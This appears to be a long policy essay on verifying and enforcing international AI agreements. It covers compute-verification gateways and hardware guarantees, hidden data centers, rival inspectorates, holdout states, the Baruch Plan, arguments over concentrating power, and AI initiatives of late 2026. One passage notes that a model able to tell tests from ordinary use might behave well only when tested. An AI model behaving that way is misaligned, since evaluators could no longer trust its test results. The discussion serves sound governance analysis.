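*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing follows the rules, and that no undeclared computing is taking place at known or hidden data centers. The following example covers a known data center.

Suppose the communities agree that no training run may use more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers. One community has 10,000 chips that can each perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a 90-day quarter, they could perform about 2.4 × 10^25, enough for two forbidden runs. The community says that it used them to answer its members' questions and train a few small models. It could prove this as follows:

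1. Inspectors count the chips and check that all connections to the outside world pass through one gateway.
2. A device at the gateway computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
3. For each small training run, the community saves the state of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors hashes of these checkpoints, which fixes its account of the run in advance.
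4. The inspectors choose records and stretches of training at random. The community sends the underlying data to a sealed computing facility, which repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.
5. The inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with physical measurements, such as the electricity the chips used.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway and calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The checkpoints follow *SciCheck* (2026), in which the verifier picks stretches of training to check using a random number generated after the trainer sent the hashes. If 5 percent of a run were invented, 60 such checks would find an invented stretch about 95 percent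 of the time.

Repeating the declared work shows that it happened but not that the machine did nothing else, so inspectors also need a way to check for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a perfect electricity meter could miss on one common type of chip. In theory it could be as much as 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. In their experiments it was at least 41 percent. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the theoretical maximum would fall to 5.9 percent under the most favorable assumptions.

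| Evidence available to the inspectors | Share of capacity that could be hidden | In the example, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter alone, theoretical maximum | 116% | Almost three forbidden runs |
| Electricity meter alone, achieved in experiments | 41% | One forbidden run |
| Meter and repeated work, best case | 5.9% | One seventh of a forbidden run |

At best, the community can prove that it completed no forbidden run that quarter. It can't prove the same for a two-year period, because a hidden run continued from quarter to quarter could reach the limit after seven quarters. To rule that out, inspectors would have to keep a running total across quarters or also check what the site has in storage. The gateway makes hidden work less useful because the results would be hard to smuggle out, though the community could still use a hidden model inside the building.

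The inspectors learn how many chips there are, how much traffic passes through, how large each declared run was and whether the samples matched. They don't see the models, the training data or the members' questions. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway so that the community and the inspectors don't have to trust the same chip. Simple optical splitters let the community see exactly what goes to the inspectors, and both sides contribute to the random numbers. But both still have to trust the sealed facility and the physical inspection of the building.

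The community loses some of its own privacy under this arrangement. To answer a challenge about any record, it has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. During that time it could not delete its members' conversations with an AI, and its own leaders or a thief might read them.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Repeating AI computations exactly to check them is hard because small rounding differences change the results. A purely mathematical proof would make repetition unnecessary, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current proofs of training as costly and difficult to use on large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cheaper record of a training run that any verifier can check while learning very little about the run.

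### Chips that enforce the limit themselves

Communities could build the rule into the chips instead of inspecting a data center from outside. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip and a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. It can sign a statement such as "this chip took part in no training run above the limit", which outsiders can check without seeing the work. It can also enforce the rule by stopping any run that reaches the limit.

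Everyone has to trust the processor and its enclosure, which is difficult if a rival made them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs each supply a processor, and that the device lock itself if the two disagree. Each bloc could also supply one of two nested enclosures. They don't think the expense would rule out the design, even if it doubled the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the device's price. Outsiders could trust the device too, as long as the blocs did not collude. That condition may not hold in a framework of 200 communities, because two large states may dislike each other and still share an interest in controlling the small ones.

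Inspectors would also need to monitor factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. An attacker who only wants to steal a finished model may need just one compromised device, which the sample would almost always miss. Tamper-evident packaging, independent testing and random assignment of devices to customers would then have to protect the model.

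Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Chips that keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations still need basic development. By one estimate, that would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. Until then, communities would have to register and monitor older chips. AI companies also make little use of the mechanisms that already exist. Some Nvidia chips can certify what software they are running, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI services it examined passed this evidence on to customers.

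### Hidden sites, cheaper training and unlisted hazards

None of these proofs covers a laboratory or data center that inspectors don't know about. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program, although the country was under international safeguards, which had concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Governments then gave inspectors access to more places and information. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, it let inspectors go anywhere at any time to confirm that its declarations were complete. Proving that a declaration is complete takes much broader access than proving that it is accurate, and the methods above mainly help with accuracy.

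Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies to find hidden data centers. These methods need little new technology, but a small, loyal group might keep its data center secret. Aarne and Petrie would also track chips from the factory onward, which works as long as few factories can make them. Both proposals deal with large amounts of computing, and Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could still obtain small amounts.

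Those small amounts become more dangerous as training requires less computation. In the data center example, up to a seventh of a forbidden run can stay hidden each quarter. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then about 13 months after the communities sign the agreement, that seventh will be enough to match what a full run at the limit could achieve at signing. The communities would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and smaller sites under inspection.

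The same trend threatens the guarantee processors. On Ansari's most optimistic schedule, they would be widespread in five and a half years. By then, at the sixfold rate, a single chip could match today's limit in under three weeks. At the older estimate of threefold a year, 100 chips would take about nine days. Aarne and Petrie reply that the most powerful models are likely to pose the greatest risk, and those will still need big data centers. That is a good answer if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defenses, but not if a fixed level of capability is enough to help someone make a virus, because more people can reach that level every year.

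Monitoring also misses hazards that nobody has listed. SecureDNA looks for pieces of known hazards and for variants that its designers predict would work the same way, so a truly new design might match nothing. Scientists can add a new threat without announcing it, but somebody has to think of it first. AI rules based on the size of a training run have a similar gap, because size is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Baker and colleagues say that even perfect proof that a model stayed below some limit would not show that the limit addresses the danger.

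Limits on what communities build are easier to verify than promises about how the resulting models will behave. A sealed facility could run an agreed set of tests on a model and report only the score, but a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave well only during the test. Inspectors could then prove that a particular model got a particular score, but not how it would behave elsewhere.

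### Several rival inspectors instead of one

A single inspectorate would have nobody overseeing it. Nielsen suggests delegating the work to bodies with different motives, and SecureDNA's split key is a small example. If each of five servers independently had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least three being compromised, enough to misuse the key, would be about 0.1 percent. A single hostile server also couldn't shut the system down, since any three of the others could run it.

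Rival inspectors can also catch more violations, depending on how they combine their findings. Suppose three bodies inspect a laboratory independently. Each has a 70 percent chance of noticing a forbidden project and a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting one.

| When the framework acts | Chance of catching a real project | Chance of accusing an innocent community |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector reports a project | 70% | 5% |
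| Any of three inspectors reports one | 97% | 14% |
| At least two of three report one | 78% | 0.7% |

If a single report were enough to justify action, the most suspicious inspector would decide whether to act, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. A sensible compromise is to let one report trigger a closer look but require two for anything harsher.

More inspectors also means more people who could leak secrets. If each of five inspecting bodies had a 2 percent chance per year of leaking a community's secrets, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 percent per year. Even accurate declarations can be dangerous. Mayhew and colleagues note that detailed, current data on where weapons are can help an enemy target them. Methods that show inspectors very little are therefore more valuable when there are many inspectors. It also helps if communities can see what information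 inspectors receive. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype AI service that keeps users' data from its own provider. Before reporting anything to the provider, the service shows the user the exact text and the reason.

Inspections disrupt ordinary work and cost money. If each of 200 communities inspected every other, one round would take 39,800 inspections, compared with 600 if each received three inspectors chosen by lot. Cost was the main reason the United States and Russia replaced the START I treaty with the less demanding New START. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical plants usually get at most three regular inspections in ten years. A virus that takes a month to make could easily be produced between two such visits, so biological monitoring would have to rely mostly on continuous checks of DNA orders.

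Rivals also argue about what inspections find. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, with on-site inspections and a joint commission for complaints. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violating it and the commission failed to settle the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that parties should raise complaints early and, where possible, privately, because public accusations make parties less willing to change their positions. In a framework, that would mean withholding some evidence, at least temporarily, from the communities whose safety depends on it.

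An earlier attempt at shared inspection failed despite technical progress. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way for the agency to check plutonium from weapons without seeing classified details. They developed a measuring system that did this, but political interest faded before they had settled how to authenticate the equipment.

But communities don't have to wait for a general agreement. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025) summarizes a proposal by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig for "demonstrative verification", in which a state tries on its own to prove that it is keeping its commitments. It publishes a detailed procedure, relies on open data and may invite independent observers. A community with a large data center could do the same and let two neighbors that distrust each other choose the samples.

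## Communities that refuse inspection, and the danger from the enforcer

A holdout is a community that refuses the inspection or limits that others accept. Inspection can't protect anyone from a holdout that keeps inspectors out. The holdout may have nothing to hide, but its neighbors can't tell. For some threats, holdouts hardly matter. An epidemic can die out even if 80 of 200 equally large communities ignore health advice. But if one release of an engineered virus could kill billions of people, a single holdout can undo everyone else's precautions.

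A community that refuses inspection is dangerous partly because plotters can move there. Suppose each of 200 communities produces one catastrophic attempt every thousand years on average, and all but one stop every attempt. The single holdout then creates a 9.5 percent risk of catastrophe over a century. If a tenth of the plotters in the other communities move to the holdout first, the risk rises to about 88 percent. A pluralist framework makes such moves easy because it guarantees everyone the right to leave their community.

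Getting every community to agree is also unlikely. If each of the 200 independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting inspection, the chance that all accept is only 13 percent. They would then have to keep accepting it. Bostrom warns that by the time one reluctant nation is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind.

### A holdout that governs itself well

Bostrom's example of a holdout is a state that refuses to watch its citizens continuously because it values personal freedom, or because its constitution gives them a right to privacy. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, Bostrom would call this state "a delinquent member of the international community" even if its institutions worked admirably. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists because it can't control its territory, though the holdout would be far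 more dangerous to outsiders.

The comparison is fair about the danger but harsh on the state, which threatens nobody and is living by its own values, as a framework is supposed to allow. But Bostrom would accept any other mechanism that prevented misuse almost perfectly. A state that rejects cameras in homes but lets inspectors check its laboratories and DNA orders might satisfy him, as long as nobody can make the virus without a laboratory. The other communities should have to show that such an alternative would fail before they call the refusal delinquent. Even then, their right to use force depends on whether they may prohibit the risk at all.

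### From payment to conquest

The others can respond to a refusal in several ways, listed here from mildest to harshest.

| Response | When it works | Who must hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The holdout wants money or technology more than it wants to refuse | Nobody, but the others need a common fund |
| Exclusion from trade or AI services | The holdout can't make or buy a substitute | Whoever supplies the goods or services |
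| Joint sanctions | Nearly all of the holdout's trading partners take part | A coalition that includes the largest economies |
| Sabotage | The project is easy to find and slow to rebuild | A few states with skilled spies and hackers |
| Conquest | The holdout has no weapon that would deter an invasion | A state or alliance stronger than any holdout |

A community that refuses inspection can be offered payment to accept it, but it has reason to want something more reliable than a promise. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel, aid and assurances about its borders. Russia, which had given one of those assurances, seized Crimea in 2014.

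Payment also gets expensive when there are several holdouts. Suppose complete coverage is worth $1 billion a year to the other communities and incomplete coverage is worth almost nothing. With ten holdouts, each knows that agreements with the other nine are worth almost nothing without its own, so each can demand most of the billion. Paying only for the disadvantage that inspection causes, as Nozick's principle suggests, would limit these demands, but it would not help with people who refuse surveillance at any price.

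**Exclusion.** A supplier's government can quickly cut off foreign users of AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

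The government was worried about hacking, and these users had not refused inspection. But the same power would work, at least for a while, against a holdout that depended on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that "coercion invites exit", and the history of satellite navigation supports them. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

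Leaving is easier with AI because of open-weight models. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A holdout relying on Kimi K3 would therefore have weaker AI, but if open models trail by only about four months, it could soon match those closed models. If the United States or China refused inspection, nobody could threaten to cut off its AI, because each supplies its own.

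**Joint sanctions.** Sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept inspections and limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but the agreement began to break down after the United States left it in 2018. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but the country had tested five more bombs by 2017. Sanctions seem to work best on a government that wants to trade and expects the other side to keep its word, while a regime willing to let its people go hungry can hold out for decades.

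Rivals may use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from building a superintelligence, but sabotage mostly just delays a community that refuses inspection. Wrecking a data center doesn't open the community's laboratories to inspectors, and it gives the community a reason to hide its next project better.

Conquest can give inspectors access to every laboratory, but the conqueror has to act before the holdout is able to retaliate, and the evidence at that stage is often weak. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, which had obstructed inspectors for years, and found no active program to make the weapons they had accused it of having. Conquest also destroys the holdout's self-government. Joint sanctions have little effect until many governments agree to them, whereas the few governments strong enough to carry out sabotage or conquest can decide to do so on their own.

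### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered a much more ambitious answer to holdouts at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system was working.

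The plan built on an earlier American report, prepared under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, that relied more on warning than on punishment. No nation would be allowed to run a dangerous plant of its own, so inspectors could treat finding one as a warning without having to work out what it was for. Baruch added punishment that no nation could veto.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, then negotiate controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto and objected to broad inspection as interference in its affairs. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

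Each side's proposal would have left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Neither government seems to have wanted an agreement enough to take much risk for it. Stalin already had a bomb project under way, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations.

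The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. According to Bostrom, there were 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. Governments settled for a much weaker system than Baruch's plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that nations own themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers, and its other members agree to do without the bomb. The system has probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low, but it came too late to prevent the arms race that the plan was meant to avoid.

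A framework could face the same difficulty with superintelligence. The community in the lead would probably want inspections to begin before it gave up its advantage, and its closest rival would want the reverse. Trading concessions in ten small steps would limit what either could lose at each step. This approach is practical for shrinking a stockpile of thousands of bombs, but it is less practical when a single superintelligence might be decisive.

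### The argument for concentrating power

The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that cheap weapons without a defense leave no good alternative to a monopoly. It predicts that advanced AI will make extremely destructive weapons so cheap and varied that neither deterrence nor defense can keep up. As training costs fall, enforcement that starts late has to be more intrusive and works less well. In the essay's scenario, the United States and China therefore take control of the leading laboratories and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. Others can still use AI, but only versions that refuse dangerous work.

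The author thinks most people could live well under this arrangement. AI would make goods so cheap that a few rulers who wanted even slightly to help could support everyone, and those rulers could use their own weapons to deter others who objected.

Bostrom grants that a dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would, in theory, be enough to deal with a vulnerable world, though he doesn't endorse a monopoly. He also suggests that a global institution might order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons while keeping some of its own in case anyone cheated. That arsenal would make the institution very attractive to capture.

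One reader of the online essay replies that many people want to dominate others, and that this desire is often stronger than their altruism. Cheap goods would not satisfy that desire. The essay's example of deterrence is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect its rulers and do nothing for the people those rulers oppress. The reader concludes that ordinary people need cheap weapons too, because firearms made peasants dangerous to knights and so gave the masses political influence. This part of the reply is much weaker. China had gunpowder for about a thousand years and was still ruled by emperors. A rebel can aim a gun at a tyrant, but a contagious virus would also kill the tyrant's subjects.

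The danger of capture remains even if the first rulers mean well. Bostrom calls a world government a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group took over the world government, it might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way to live. Outsiders have often corrected such failures, as when Allied armies ended Nazi rule in Germany. People have also been able to leave, as nearly three million did from East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Under a world enforcer, there would be no outside army and nowhere to escape to, so Nozick's right to leave would be worthless.

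The enforcer's AI may also be unaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers never intended. One project is less likely to produce such an AI than several equally careful ones, which is an advantage of concentration. But a state racing to become the enforcer might take less care and lose that advantage, and its rivals might attack before it succeeded.

The essay makes a strong case that some enforcement is necessary if these weapons exist, but it is less convincing about how much power the enforcer needs. Stopping a few kinds of project requires the ability to find and close them, which does not by itself show that two governments must control all advanced AI.

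### Comparing the two dangers

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that letting dangerous technology spread openly carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. With 200 capable communities, this means each would cause one about every 40,000 years. An enforcer reduces the hazard to 0.05 percent a year, but there is also a yearly chance c that someone captures the enforcer and rules permanently. If permanent capture is half as bad as the catastrophe, enforcement is better when

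0.05% + c/2 < 0.5%

This holds only while c is below 0.9 percent a year. That limit is less strict than it sounds, because a 0.9 percent yearly chance adds up to about 60 percent over a century.

| Yearly hazard with open spread | Yearly hazard left under enforcement | How bad capture is, compared with catastrophe | Enforcement is better if yearly capture risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | Half as bad | 0.9% |
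| 0.5% | 0.05% | Equally bad | 0.45% |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | A tenth as bad | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | Half as bad | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | Half as bad | 0.1% |
| 18% | 0.05% | Half as bad | 36% |

In the last row, where each of the 200 communities has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, almost any enforcer would be better than none. If the hazard from open spread is only 0.1 percent, hardly any enforcer would be safe enough.

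Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The hazard from open spread depends on whether cheap means of mass destruction exist and how many people would use them. The hazard that remains under enforcement depends on how many projects stay hidden. There has never been a world enforcer, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk of capture. Coups and collapsed democracies give a rough idea of how often people seize national governments, but those governments had neighboring states and lacked superintelligence. How bad permanent capture would be is partly a moral question and depends on who rules.

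The comparison also leaves out the harm that setting up the enforcer could cause. If c is 0.2 percent, enforcement in the first row has a net benefit equivalent to cutting catastrophe risk by 0.35 percentage points a year. If setting up the enforcer carried a 5 percent risk of a war as bad as the catastrophe, that benefit would take about 14 years to offset the risk.

### Enforcers with limits

On these numbers, the better enforcer is one that is hard to capture or that could do little harm if captured. The most obvious way to reduce the harm is to limit the enforcer to a short list of technologies. Bostrom's argument supports a power to prevent the worst outcomes, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and that power need not cover ordinary disputes. A community could keep its religion, schools and economic system as long as it stayed away from the listed technologies.

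An enforcer strong enough to close any laboratory is probably strong enough to ignore the limits on its authority. It would be less dangerous without troops of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone, so capturing the agency would not give anyone an army. But the council may not act on the report.

A framework could also divide the power among several enforcers that need each other's consent to act. Suppose each enforcer independently has a 2 percent chance of being captured in a given year and a 90 percent chance of agreeing to act against a real violation.

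| Consent required | Yearly chance that enough enforcers are captured to act wrongly | Chance of acting against a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer decides alone | 2% | 90% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 97% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 73% |

Requiring two of three enforcers to agree is better than a single enforcer on both counts. Requiring all three is safest against capture, but it gives each a veto, which is the problem Baruch wanted to avoid. The advantage of the two-of-three rule depends on the enforcers remaining rivals. If there were a 1 percent yearly chance that two large states agreed to dominate the smaller communities together, most of the risk of abuse would come from collusion. One remedy is to give the third vote to a body that the small communities choose, and to require its consent for anything harsher than sanctions.

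Making an enforcer's powers temporary also limits the risk, but only if someone else is strong enough to enforce the expiry date. If the chance of capture is 1 percent a year, the total risk is about 5 percent over five years and 63 percent over a century. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months in emergencies, and for a long time they gave up their powers as expected. But in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and nobody who objected had an army to match his.

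Temporary powers also suit only temporary dangers, such as those that last until defenders install air filters or fix old software. If a weapon will never have a defense, the original danger returns when the enforcer's mandate ends. A reasonable compromise is a short list, two of three votes and a mandate that ends unless the communities renew it. This would still fail against a large state that refused inspection and had the weapons to resist.

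### Agreements in late 2026

The main international initiatives on AI in late 2026 are much weaker than any of these designs. None of them lets inspectors enter a country that refuses, and none sets a penalty for refusing.

| Initiative | Inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | None announced | None announced |
| White House Accord | Internal and external audits of companies | None, since it is voluntary |
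| Paris Call | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
| Call by 21 countries and the European Commission | Asks for mandatory testing | Not yet an agreement |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Asks for independent oversight | Not yet an agreement |

The US–China talks matter most because the US and China are the two states that others could not easily force to accept inspection. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. The Chinese account included a call to keep AI under human control. The talks are a start, but they have not yet produced anything an inspector could check.

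Under the White House Accord of September 29, six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. External audits are a form of inspection, but a company in another country can ignore them.

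The Paris Call of November 9, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes both governments and companies. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, and agree to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they agree only to explore whether a formal mechanism for this would help.

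The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories to the declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk. The shutdown mechanisms would be useful in an emergency, but each developer controls its own.

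In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar appeal at a summit in Barbados on November 23. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to agree within a year on a system for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. He told the Security Council the next day that this requires common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wants AI companies to be accountable the way makers of aircraft and medicines are. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks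 On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) adds that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea.

The Barbados summit also showed what many smaller states want in return. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power. Xinhua reports that they also urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. These aims are compatible if the pools come with inspection, but they conflict if countries building AI on their own terms can refuse inspection.

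For now, the strongest means of enforcement lies outside all these agreements. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. The Center for American Progress calls the American use of export controls against Anthropic's models unprecedented. It also says the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models in August but did not publish it. The June order came without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. No state could have avoided this severe penalty by accepting inspection.

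Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access, run open-weight models as a backup and pool computing power with their neighbors. Backup models and pooled computing power would make it harder to punish a holdout by cutting off its AI. Guaranteed access could be part of a bargain in which suppliers promise not to cut off any state that accepts inspection. This would give smaller states a reason to let inspectors in, but the bargain would cover the most dangerous projects only if the suppliers accepted inspection too. The offer will also become less attractive each year if open models stay only a few months behind the leading ones.
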